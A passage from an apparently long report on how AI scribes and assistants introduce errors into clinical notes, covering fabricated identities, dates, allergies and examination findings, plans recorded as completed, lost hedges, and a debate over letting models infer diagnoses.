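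The scheme has three levels. The top level consists of Hose and colleagues' four classes. The second has thirteen categories for how an error came about, such as a wrong dose, a reversed denial or a statement credited to the wrong person. Fox and colleagues did not search for two of these categories (drug and code terminology, and stigmatizing language), so the audit has no rates for them. For the third level, software sorted the findings into 17 groups by the similarity of their descriptions. Invented patient identity was the second largest group. Repeating the process with different random starting points gave 20 and 21 groups, so the exact number is largely arbitrary.

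The second level is the most useful for brief notes. It has one category for plans written as done or possibilities written as definite, and another for history written as examination findings.

### Five errors under four schemes

The table below classifies five errors under each scheme. The first two come from Copilot's record of the drinking cup, and the other three from the scribe audit. For those three, the entries under Fox and colleagues' scheme come from their analysis. All other entries are based on the published definitions.

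| Error | Hose and colleagues | Asgari and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record gives the summer visit a purpose that isn't in the note | Addition | Hallucination (fabrication) | Hallucination if the purpose is wrong, otherwise no error | Addition (fabricated content) |
| The caregiver's report of practice at home appears under Objective, with no speaker | Misplaced text | No error, since the source supports the sentence | No clear class | Misplaced text, or addition (history written as examination) |
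| A heart tracing (ECG) that staff still had to arrange appears as done | Wrong output | Hallucination, with no type that fits well | Accidental inclusion | Wrong output (plan written as done) |
| The patient answered a question about allergies, but the note has no allergy status | Omission | Omission | Accidental omission | Omission |
| The clinician withdrew a proposed splint, but the note has it applied | Wrong output, read broadly | Hallucination, with no type that fits well | Accidental inclusion | No category |

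The schemes agree fully only on the missing allergy status. The coarser ones group the ECG error with different kinds of error. Under Asgari and colleagues' definitions it is a hallucination, just like an invented name, so a reader of the totals can't tell how often the model recorded a plan as a fact. The four classes group it with wrong doses and mistaken identities, and Taylor and colleagues' survey groups it with statements credited to the wrong speaker. Only Fox and colleagues' second level identifies it as hardened certainty.

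The caregiver's report is harder to classify. A reviewer who asks only whether the source supports each sentence will pass it, because the caregiver did say it. Copilot changed how the therapist appears to have learned it, which readers infer from the heading. Even Fox and colleagues' scheme has two categories that could apply, and they belong to different top-level classes. They counted a temperature that a patient had taken at home as an addition when it appeared among the measured vital signs, so they might do the same here.

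*A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, a study of software that prepares a patient's history, covers both faults with five categories instead of thirteen. They are omission, unsupported addition, polarity error (swapping a positive finding for a negative one), "semantic overinterpretation" (a stronger clinical interpretation than the information supports) and misclassification (relevant information put in the wrong category). For someone checking records against scratch notes, this looks like a better starting point than Hose and colleagues' four classes, though a plan recorded as already carried out would fit "overinterpretation" only loosely.

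None of these schemes names the opposite of hardening, in which a model turns a decision into a possibility, though this can be just as serious. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested five scribes on 14 simulated visits and judged only one error to carry a risk of death. A physician had decided to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start a specific antibiotic. In the scribe's note, admission was something to consider, and antibiotics would follow only if tests confirmed an infection.

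Errors can also be sorted by where they arise. Kuhn's *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) divides them among the microphone and transcription, the identification of speakers, and the writing of the note, and it counts overstated certainty as a writing error. A model that expands typed scratch notes has no audio to transcribe and no voices to tell apart, so most of its errors must come from the writing stage. The model can still credit a statement to the wrong person, but only by misreading the note or dropping the speaker's name.

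### The splint that the clinician took back

The last error in the table is the only one that Fox and colleagues could not classify. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica". The patient was to have a brace instead. Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and scribe B made the same kind of mistake.

Fox and colleagues argue that this is a separate kind of failure. The scribe recorded a withdrawn proposal as the final decision. It didn't invent the splint, which the clinician had mentioned, or reverse a denial. However, all 11 findings come from this one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often. A language model judged in a single call that the failure fitted no category, and no person reviewed that judgment. But Taylor and colleagues' "accidental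 inclusion" describes it quite well, since the splint was discussed and the statement about it was inaccurate.

The same thing could happen with brief notes. A therapist who has a change of mind while writing in a hurry may leave both versions in the note, for example "try straw" and, further down, "no straw yet, cup first". The later line cancels the earlier one, but a model that treats them as separate facts will put both in the Plan.

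### Why expansion shifts the balance towards additions

Earlier audits of notes written from conversations found mostly omissions. The highest share comes from a 2024 study by Kernberg and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT-4 transcripts of visits, as Fox and colleagues report in their comparison:

| Share of all errors | Omission | Addition | Wrong output | Irrelevant or misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
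| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% | 10.5% | 3.2% | No such class |
| Biro, product A | 83% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% | Not separate | Not separate | No such class |
| Biro, product B | 54% | 11% | 10% | 25% |
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% | 29.3% | 33.5% | 7.4% |

(The remaining 6.6% of Fox and colleagues' findings matched none of the keywords that their software used for sorting.)

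Scribes still leave things out, even though omissions made up a low share of the errors in the 2026 audit. The models that tried to refute each error upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions, because it is easier to argue that a missing fact didn't matter than that an invented one was there. When Fox and colleagues counted affected notes instead, they found omissions in 15.4%, close to the 18% that Taylor's physicians reported.

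Omissions are common with scribes partly because a conversation contains much more than the note. In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, the average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note had 29.

The scratch note about the drinking cup contains only about a dozen statements, so a model expanding it has little to omit and much more room to add. Tentative claims restated as certain, and additions, should make up a larger share of the errors than they do with scribes. This is an inference from the difference in length, because none of these audits used brief notes.

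Omissions would still occur, and each could matter more because the writer had already left out trivial details. The telephone call that Copilot omitted is an example.

The number of omissions also depends on what the reviewer compares the record with. If neither the scratch note nor the record mentions how the student handled the cup at lunch, a reviewer who compares the two will find no omission. A therapist answering Taylor and colleagues' question about what they would have written unaided might well report one. The model cannot honestly avoid that omission from the note alone. It would have to ask the therapist or guess, so a clinic that scores drafts only on such omissions would reward guessing.

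## Details that nobody recorded

A fabrication is an unsupported claim that adds a new fact, such as a name, a date or an examination finding. Fabrications tend to appear where a record normally holds a particular kind of detail and the source doesn't supply one. The scribe audit by Fox and colleagues shows this best. Seven of its 17 groups of similar findings consist largely of invented details:

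| What the scribe supplied | Findings | Estimated distinct errors | Consultations | Findings graded critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | 79 |
| A calendar date for words such as "yesterday" | 44 | 20 | 17 | 12 |
| Examination findings after a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | 42 |
| Details of a symptom, such as its timing or effect on sleep | 28 | No estimate | 12 | 19 |
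| A year for a vague date such as "last December" | 21 | No estimate | 2 | 2 |
| Advice nobody gave, or denials of symptoms nobody asked about | 20 | No estimate | 8 | 15 |
| Unmeasured or garbled values among the vital signs | 13 | No estimate | 4 | 11 |

Some findings repeat the same error, so the number of consultations affected is a better guide to how widespread a problem is than the number of findings. Invented names and sexes came from 34 of the 142 consultations, while all 21 invented years came from two.

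An error is graded "critical" if it would plausibly change what a clinician does or affect the patient's safety. A language model assigned the grades. Two clinicians who regraded small samples agreed with it on 25 of 32 findings and never differed by more than one level.

### Names, sexes and dates

A scribe needs the patient's sex for the opening line of the history and for the pronouns that follow. In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy that nobody had mentioned. Another patient gave his name as John Smith, and the note described him as "a 32-year-old woman". Scribe A described several patients as female from the first line, though nothing in the consultation established their sex.

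"Gemzar" is odd enough as a name for a reader to notice, but an invented common first name isn't, and a guess at the patient's sex will often be right. If the name is wrong, someone could file the note in another person's chart. If the sex is wrong, a later reader could rule out a diagnosis that is specific to one sex.

A linked patient record, which the scribes in the audit lacked, would supply many of these names and sexes. Excluding only the identity group lowers the share of notes with at least one finding from 31.3% to 27.3%. A linked product's error rate could be higher or lower than that, because a patient record might not prevent all the identity errors and might prevent some other errors. The audit also didn't count how often a scribe left an unknown name blank, so it can't show how strong the tendency to invent one is.

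Someone who pastes scratch notes into a general-purpose assistant is in much the same position as the scribes in the audit, often because they left details out on purpose. The therapist who wrote about the drinking cup asked for a record without identifying information, to protect the child's privacy. If such a note refers only to "student" or "client", the model has to repeat the noun, write "they", or guess a pronoun.

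Dates are harder to judge, because replacing "yesterday" with a date often helps someone who reads the record a month later. When one patient said a pain "started yesterday", scribe C wrote "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". It got the date by counting back from the day the researchers ran the recording through it. In a clinic, that would normally be the day of the visit, and the calculation would be reasonable. Fox and colleagues object mainly that the note presents a calculated date as something the patient said.

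The invented years are harder to excuse. The model changed a patient's "last December" to December 2025, which conflicted with the age the patient had given. An error like this can make an old problem look new, and doctors investigate the two differently.

A delay in writing up a brief note adds another way to get a date wrong. Suppose a therapist writes "fell yesterday" in a note on Monday and has a model expand it on Thursday. A model that counts back from Thursday will date the fall to Wednesday, two days after the visit at which the family reported it. Typing the session date at the top of the note would remove that ambiguity.

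### Examinations and measurements

The Objective part of a SOAP note calls for examination findings, which a clinician can't get over the telephone, but Scribes B and C included them in their notes of telephone calls. During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Yet Scribe C's note contains a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash.

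Fox and colleagues describe these errors as history rewritten as examination. The patient says what the rash looks like, and the scribe records that as something a clinician saw. The result is plausible because patients and doctors use many of the same words for a rash, but it is harmful because a colleague may assume that a clinician has already looked at the rash and found it unremarkable. This is the only group in the table whose findings were all graded critical. The researchers could not calculate a rate for it because they had no reliable list of which other consultations took place by telephone.

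A scribe can also turn advice into an examination finding. Doctors often tell patients to seek urgent help if a rash doesn't fade under pressure, because that can be a sign of meningitis. One patient in the audit had a rash that did fade, but the scribe turned the warning into a finding that it didn't. The models that reviewed the proposed errors rejected this one, but an independent clinician who didn't know their verdict judged it genuine and critical.

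The same problem occurs with vital signs. One patient had taken their own temperature at home and reported 37°C. Scribe C listed it among the measured vital signs and also garbled it into 13.7°C. A reader will probably catch a value that strange. A correctly copied 37°C could mislead more easily because it would look like a reading staff took during the visit, and the patient might have developed a fever since taking it. A therapist's scratch note can itself create this ambiguity if it contains only "temp 37" and not who took the reading.

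### Symptoms, advice and allergies

A thorough history describes where a symptom is, when it occurs, how bad it is and what it interferes with. Patients rarely cover all of this unprompted, and clinicians don't always ask. Scribe B filled one such gap by recording that a patient's symptoms affected their sleep, though nobody had mentioned sleep. The addition is believable because many illnesses disturb sleep, but it makes the illness look worse than the patient reported and could influence a decision about treatment or time off work.

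Records also document the advice a clinician gave. In one consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin. Scribe C recorded that the clinician had explained those risks during the visit. The words in the false sentence all came from the conversation, and clinicians often do give this advice after asking such a question. The patient may never hear the warning, because the next doctor will read that someone has already given it. If the patient later complains of a bleed, the record will also be evidence that they knew the risk.

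Denials are harder to assess, because even a good one usually rephrases the question. Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had tried a scribe with actors as patients. One psychiatrist had asked, "could you hear any voices", and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist liked the professional wording, which is fair if the patient said no. Bokhari and colleagues warn that the same phrase could appear when the clinician never asked, and a reader couldn't tell the difference. The format in that study did leave some gaps visible, since the scribe marked parts of the assessment "not done" and stated that nobody had assessed the patient's forensic history (any past involvement with the law). Even so, one psychiatrist noticed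 inventions, such as a patient's mood described as "euphoric" when it wasn't.

In the most alarming case in the scribe audit, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. Scribe B wrote down a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack, so a doctor who trusted this entry might withhold a drug the patient needed.

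An allergy field is meant to be filled in, and aspirin is a likely word in a note about chest pain. "No known allergies" would have been just as much of a guess, with the opposite danger of hiding a real allergy. The only faithful entry was that the answer was inaudible. Fox and colleagues place this case in their largest group, 111 findings about allergies and medicines from 33 consultations. Most of these findings aren't fabrications, and only 20 came from the search for invented content.

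Some wrong drug names in the group may be mishearings. In one note, the antihistamine cetirizine replaced Cetraben, a skin cream with a similar-sounding name. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a cardiology clinic, gives a Dutch example in which the heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient "reports no fun". Typed notes can't be misheard, but an ambiguous abbreviation might cause a similar error. The same clinic also found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described their cancer history. That error doesn't require mishearing, so a scratch note with a history of cancer treatment above an empty Plan could lead to the same sentence.

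### Reports from clinics and a test in Ontario

Clinicians who use scribes at work report invented details in the same parts of the record as the scribe audit, which involved no real patients. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial in the outpatient clinics of an Australian hospital service. Of the 43 clinicians who answered a survey, 47% had seen the scribe invent something. Their examples included medications, allergies, weight, blood pressure, living arrangements and smoking status, nearly all of which have a standard place in a medical record.

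That percentage counts people who noticed at least one invention, so it isn't an error rate for notes. About a fifth of them, roughly four people, said inventions were frequent. When a senior clinician compared 18 of the scribe's notes with transcripts, the average score for freedom from hallucination was 4.83 out of 5. Even if few notes contained inventions, half the clinicians could still have seen at least one over four months.

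Substance use is another standard item in a patient's history. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports on a patient who agreed to AI transcription and then found that a medical letter recorded drug use that had never happened. Either a misheard word or an invention can produce an entry like this, and it is hard to tell which occurred without the recording.

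A test in Ontario covered many more products. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, wanted a list of approved scribes that doctors, therapists and other health professionals could choose from. It sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings of a clinician talking with a patient. The bidders ran the recordings through their own systems and sent back notes, which medical professionals from two provincial health organizations assessed. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviews those assessments.

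Nine of the 20 approved scribes fabricated content. Some added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned in the recordings, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Others stated that the patient had anxiety, or that there were "no masses found", though neither had come up. The assessors also found that 12 of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and that 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

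Two recordings per product are too few to estimate how often any one product invents details, but they do show that the problem isn't confined to one or two vendors. The procedure may also have made the products look better than they are. Vendors produced the notes out of the assessors' sight. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario notes that they could have processed a recording several times. They could then have submitted the best result.

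Fabrication had little effect on who won approval. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 points, about 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a scribe could get zero for it and still qualify. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

### Routine normal findings

Unlike invented referrals, normal findings with little basis, such as "no masses found", also appear in records written by clinicians. Medical records are full of stock phrases such as "no acute distress" and "lungs clear", and record software can insert whole blocks of them automatically. A fair assessment of what models invent has to account for this habit.

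Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, measured how closely doctors' records matched what they did, before scribes built on language models existed. They followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 visits at two American hospitals. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. Observers recorded the conversations and ticked off each step of the physical examination, and the researchers compared these observations with the signed records.

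The researchers could confirm only 38.5% of the body systems whose symptoms doctors had documented as reviewed, and 53.2% of those documented as examined. Much of the shortfall in reviewed systems came from the sentence "all other systems negative", which the researchers read as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they ignored this sentence, the share they could confirm rose to 54.2%. In a typical record, the doctor claimed to have reviewed 14 systems when the conversation had covered five.

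The doctors generally examined the part of the body relevant to the patient's complaint, and most unsupported entries concerned other parts. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, but could not confirm 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose or throat. Unsupported entries may be even more common than this, because three other doctors withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose.

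American rules had tied payment to documentation since the 1990s, which gave doctors a reason to list more body systems. Recording an examination that never took place could help justify a bill. Models also learn what a complete note looks like from records that contain such entries.

Stock phrases vary in how much examination they imply. A doctor can see that a patient is in "no acute distress" by walking into the room. Berdahl and colleagues didn't try to verify phrases such as "respirations unlabored", because these don't imply any action an observer could check. But "lungs clear to auscultation" implies that somebody used a stethoscope.

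When a therapist's scratch note doesn't mention a child's mood, the mood may have been unremarkable, or the therapist may have been too busy with another part of the session to notice it. The therapist may remember which it was, but a model never saw the child. If it writes "in good spirits," the phrase is a guess, and the therapist who reads the draft has to decide whether it matches a memory or only sounds right.

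The scribe audit probably contains few errors of this kind, because Fox and colleagues told their reviewing models to reject any proposed error that was "a normal documentation convention". That rule is defensible for phrases describing what anyone present could see at a glance, and a clinic checking its own records could reasonably count them separately. But "lungs clear" should count as an invented examination whenever the notes don't mention an examination, even if many doctors write it out of habit.

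## Interpretation and certainty that the notes do not carry

An invented temperature or allergy is a new item in the record, so someone comparing the record with the notes may notice it. A model can also keep to the topics in the notes but change what is said about them. It can turn a description of a child's behaviour into a diagnosis, a parent's report into something the therapist saw, or a planned test into a completed one. Someone who checks only whether the notes mention each topic will miss these errors.

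### From "anxious" to "has anxiety"

KidsAbility's therapists encountered these changes while working from scratch notes. Kupferschmidt and colleagues interviewed the ten therapists in the pilot twice, before and after they used Copilot and KAUWbot, and interviewed ten other clinicians at the centre once. The 20-to-35-minute interviews covered how people take notes, how long the paperwork takes and what they thought of using AI for it. The researchers grouped the answers into themes.

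One therapist in the pilot complained that the software "caused a lot of errors in writing". When the therapist wrote that a child was anxious, the record sometimes stated that the child has anxiety. "I can't say that," the therapist told the interviewers.

A child can be anxious for ten minutes because a fire alarm went off, but "has anxiety" describes a lasting condition, and in a clinical record it usually means that somebody qualified has diagnosed it. Occupational therapists routinely describe how a child copes with a session, but a physician or psychologist would normally diagnose an anxiety disorder. A teacher or doctor who reads the record could reasonably conclude that one of them has already assessed the child, and other clinicians may copy the diagnosis into their own records.

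The interviews can't show how often this happened, and the researchers didn't compare scratch notes with records. The therapist's published remarks don't identify which of the two systems made the change.

### Reports that become observations

The software turned one therapist's purely reported information into observations. It also misfiled another therapist's notes, which were largely updates from families, by leaving the Subjective heading empty and putting the updates in the Plan. Under Plan, "Practising with a straw at bedtime" reads as homework for the family rather than a report of what they are doing at home.

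If a mother reports that her son refuses to hold a pencil, a therapist will probably want to see him try. If the record presents the refusal as something a therapist observed, the next therapist may not check it. The therapist who signed the record may also have to defend an observation they never made in a complaint or funding dispute.

Shorthand makes this mistake easy. A therapist who writes "won't hold pencil" leaves out who said so because they remember it. To expand the note into a full sentence, the model has to choose between "His mother reports that he won't hold a pencil" and "He refused to hold a pencil during the session", or write something vague under a heading that implies one or the other. A transcript often makes clear who was speaking, which gives an AI scribe a better chance of getting this right, but scribes still make errors, such as the examination findings they recorded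 from telephone calls.

### Plans, options and guesses that become facts

Scratch notes often lack verbs as well as speakers. "Refer SLP" could mean that the therapist has referred the child to a speech-language pathologist, will do so, or wants to discuss it with the family. The therapist knows which is meant, but the model has to pick a tense. If it writes "Referred to speech-language pathology", the referral may never get sent. This is certainty hardening, and it can happen even when the model adds no new facts.

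The best examples come from the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, where the source was a recorded or scripted consultation. In one group of 32 findings, from 11 consultations, the scribes recorded planned tests as done. In one case, the clinician meant to arrange an ECG with reception if a slot was free, but scribe C recorded it as performed in clinic that day. A colleague who reads this will look for a result, or assume that it was normal, when the patient still needs the test.

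In a second group of 14 findings, from four consultations, the scribes recorded options as prescriptions or orders. In one consultation, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and scribe C listed both as issued. Each of the three scribes contributed to at least one of the two groups, and the grading model rated 44 of the 46 findings critical.

Scribes can also make numbers look more certain than they were. One patient recalled an HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, of about 7.7%, and Scribe B recorded 7.0% without qualification. Even an unqualified "7.7%" would have looked like a laboratory result rather than a figure the patient half remembered. In another consultation, a clinician guessed at a patient's medicines and the patient gave an ambiguous "yes". Two scribes wrote this up as a confirmed list of current medication.

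The models that reviewed the proposed errors rejected that last case, though an independent clinician judged it genuine and critical. They upheld only 25 of the 552 errors proposed by the search for plans or possibilities written as done or definite. That was 4.5%, the lowest share of any search, so at least 21 of the 46 findings described above must have come from other searches. For wrong doses and measurements, the share was 32.2%. Fox and colleagues explain that a reviewer can settle a dose by looking at the text, but has to judge how firm a statement the source allowed. They think their audit understates plans written as done or definite more than any other kind of error.

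### How often models lose hedges

The studies that count how often models drop hedges (words such as "possible" or "may" that signal doubt) all used finished prose as the source. Their rates don't apply directly to scratch notes, but they show which way models tend to err.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, took 1,200 hospital discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program found 9,184 places where a phrase such as "likely", "cannot exclude" or "no evidence of" qualified a medical finding, and sorted the phrases into five levels. Three models then summarized each document for the next clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. Each model did both tasks twice, once with a basic prompt and once with an added instruction to use only the source, add no diagnoses and keep hedged statements hedged.

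| Task and prompt | Findings kept | Kept findings at the original level | Kept findings written as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician, basic prompt | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for a clinician, added instruction | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Rewrite for a patient, basic prompt | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Rewrite for a patient, added instruction | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

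Of the findings they kept with the basic prompt, the models wrote roughly two in five as definite. They rarely made the opposite error, adding doubt to only 1% or 2%. These figures need some care. About a third of the phrases are firm negatives such as "no pneumonia", so the first figure doesn't measure only the loss of words like "possibly". Reviewers also found that the program had extracted only 82% of a sample of phrases correctly.

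Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, and it chose the right level 78% of the time, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause. They suggest that the model can recognize a hedge but gives it little priority when writing short, fluent text.

Single sentences give a cleaner comparison. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which sentence in each pair sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. The level of certainty changed in 24% to 38% of the paraphrases. For example, one report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for an unusual space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

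Across this task and a plain-language version of it, four of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it. Newer and larger models still had the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the X-ray sentences, compared with 29% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

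People disagree a lot about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so any measure of how certain a sentence sounds is rough. In a check with 129 people, though, GPT-5.4-mini matched the group's average view better than a typical member did.

When the models rewrote whole X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. This figure isn't directly comparable with the two findings in five, because Du and colleagues looked only at findings with a hedge or a negative attached, whereas Belem and colleagues counted every sentence they could match, including many that probably had no hedge. A record could therefore be accurate in nearly all its sentences and still overstate the certainty of many of the few that expressed doubt. Belem and colleagues have also validated their method less thoroughly for whole documents.

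A related problem is widening, where a model turns a statement about one occasion into a general one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of research papers from ten models, all of them now old. They checked whether the summaries turned a result about a stated number of people into a claim about people in general, moved a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For the same medical articles, the odds that a summary contained such a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher for models than for expert human writers. Llama 3.3 broadened conclusions in about 70% of cases, while Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts.

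The change of tense is easy to recognize in clinical records. Copilot's record of the drinking cup turned a skill the child had practised once or twice into "Drinks independently at home". Changing "was anxious" to "has anxiety" likewise turns a mood into an ongoing condition.

When Du and colleagues explicitly told the models to keep hedges, the share of findings at the original level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points. Vaguer instructions are less reliable. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, broad conclusions were more likely when the models were told to avoid inaccuracies than when they were simply asked for a summary. Belem and colleagues tried several instructions on sentences from research papers, and only the one that mentioned certainty stopped the models from raising it more often than they lowered it. About 40% of the sentences still changed in one direction or the other.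 These last two studies disagree about another simple remedy, making the models' word choice less random. It made broad conclusions much rarer in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests but changes in certainty more common in Belem and colleagues' tests.

These source texts all expressed doubt in words, but in a scratch note the only sign of doubt may be a single character. Du and colleagues include the question mark in their list of hedges because clinicians use it to mark something they still have to check. When a model expands "?ADHD" into a sentence, it has to keep that doubt. If it drops the question mark as a stray character, the record will present the child's suspected ADHD as a diagnosis.

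### The case for letting models infer

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), writing for the clinical documentation software company Augnito, argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that much of what checkers flag as unsupported is good clinical writing. They point out that to write a good record, clinicians translate everyday language into medical terms, sum up normal findings in stock phrases and work out a diagnosis that nobody said aloud. A checker that requires explicit wording for every claim will count all of this as error. Training models to lower that error count could then produce records that contain no clinical reasoning.

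They tested the effect on SOAP notes that a model had written from 100 consultation transcripts. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to check another model's text for errors, first flagged every claim that the transcript didn't explicitly state. On average, it flagged 35.2% of claims. The researchers then gave the judge access to databases of medical terms and drug names, and told it to accept paraphrases, standard summary phrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It was to call a claim a hallucination only as a last resort. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators flagged.

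Part of the argument is right. The first judge objected to "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and to the generic drug name lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Neither substitution is an error under any sensible definition of faithfulness.

But the new instructions allowed both synonyms and unstated diagnoses, and the paper doesn't report how much each contributed to the drop of 26 percentage points. A judge that accepted synonyms but rejected unstated diagnoses would have produced a figure between the original and the revised ones. That figure would have been the most useful one for this dispute, because hardly anyone objects to synonyms such as "emesis" for vomiting.

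The match with human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper compares only averages. Two checkers could each flag one claim in ten without ever flagging the same claim.

### One consultation in five tiers

Vachhani and colleagues sort claims into five tiers and illustrate them with a full consultation. A man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals, and has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The doctor finds tenderness, stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug that protects the stomach lining and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor never names a disease. When the patient asks whether it is serious, the doctor says, "We'll need to do some tests."

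| Tier | Verdict | In the consultation | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | Supported | The patient once got a rash from penicillin | Penicillin allergy |
| 2. Paraphrase, or another name for the same drug | Supported | "No vomiting"; the patient takes Zestril | "Without emesis"; takes lisinopril |
| 3. Inference | Supported | Burning pain, daily ibuprofen, a father with ulcers, a test for *H. pylori* | "Peptic ulcer disease" |
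| 4. Overreach | Hallucinated | Nothing about cancer in the family | Family history of colorectal cancer |
| 5. Contradiction | Hallucinated | Penicillin is the only allergy mentioned | Allergy to sulfonamides |

The claims in the last two rows don't appear in the record that the paper prints, so they don't show whether the lenient judge would catch the several faults in that record.

The patient said that the pain "sometimes wakes me up", but the record says it was "frequently awakening him from sleep". He had smoked for about fifteen years, and the record gives a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so the figure implies a pack a day, but the patient never said how much he smoked. The record also gives his age as 54, which nobody mentioned. The first two claims stay on topic and use proper medical language, so a judge in a hurry could accept them as paraphrases.

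The judge's instructions allow the phrase "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal. The paper accepts the phrase here on that ground, but nobody in the consultation mentions vital signs. The judge would have had to infer that they were normal before using them to justify the phrase.

The diagnosis is the hardest case to judge. The record has "Peptic ulcer disease" with no "likely", whereas the paper's general example of a legitimate inference is "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease). An ulcer is a good guess, and a clinician might well write it down, but inflammation of the stomach lining can cause similar pain. Doctors usually confirm an ulcer by looking at it with a camera, which the record lists only as something to consider later.

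The tiers sort claims by where their content came from, not by how firmly the record states them. A judge can place both "possible ulcer" and "ulcer" in the third tier, although the consultation supports only "possible ulcer". Checking content and certainty separately would address much of Augnito's complaint without accepting claims stated more firmly than the consultation supports. It would not settle whether a model should suggest an ulcer at all.

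### Whose inference it is

Vachhani and colleagues defend inference by describing what physicians do. A physician who writes "peptic ulcer disease" has pressed on the patient's abdomen, watched his face and weighed other explanations. The model works only from the words in the notes. It may arrive at the same diagnosis, but readers of the record will assume that a physician examined the patient and considered the alternatives.

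A diagnosis in a model's draft can reasonably be treated as the physician's own if the physician considers it, agrees and signs. Hospitals already work this way when a senior doctor signs a trainee's draft, but the comparison is weak because the trainee usually saw the patient and can explain the reasoning later. If the physician only skims the model's draft, the record contains a medical judgement that no clinician made, and nothing on the page distinguishes it from the others.

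Fox and colleagues report that Australia's regulator makes the same distinction. It applies medical device rules to a scribe that generates a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician didn't state, but not to one that only transcribes conversations. By that test, writing "Peptic ulcer disease" after this consultation would count as more than clerical work. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation isn't considered a medical device, on the basis that the clinician reviews the summary.

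A scribe that refuses to infer can still record the diagnoses that the clinician stated. Scribe A in the audit often left them out, which accounts for 53 findings from 22 consultations. In one consultation, the clinician told a patient that the symptoms were "suggestive of something called gastroenteritis", and the record contained the resulting advice but no diagnosis to explain it. Augnito's worry about records without reasoning is justified here, but the scribe could have avoided the problem by writing down what the clinician said, including "suggestive of".

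Some clinicians would welcome a model's ideas. One at KidsAbility wondered whether it might bring up things they had missed, but also worried that it "could skew your information". A suggestion written into the draft already reads as the clinician's conclusion. Showing it beside the draft would offer the same benefit and let the clinician decide whether it belongs in the record.

### When the writer left the diagnosis out

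Suppose the doctor had seen the same patient without a recording and written: "Burning epigastric pain 3 wks, worse after food. Ibuprofen daily 6 mo. Stop ibuprofen, start PPI, H. pylori test, review 4 wks." (A PPI is the stomach-protecting drug.) A model could infer an ulcer from this note almost as easily as from the conversation.

The missing diagnosis is some evidence, though not proof, that the doctor was waiting for the test. In a conversation, a doctor may keep a diagnosis to themselves to avoid alarming the patient, so its absence from a transcript reveals little about what the doctor thought. But this doctor was writing a private note, with nobody to reassure, and could have added "?ulcer" in a second. Still, people leave things they expect to remember out of brief notes, and an experienced doctor might think the diagnosis too obvious to write down. The model can't tell which of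 these happened, and only the doctor can settle it.

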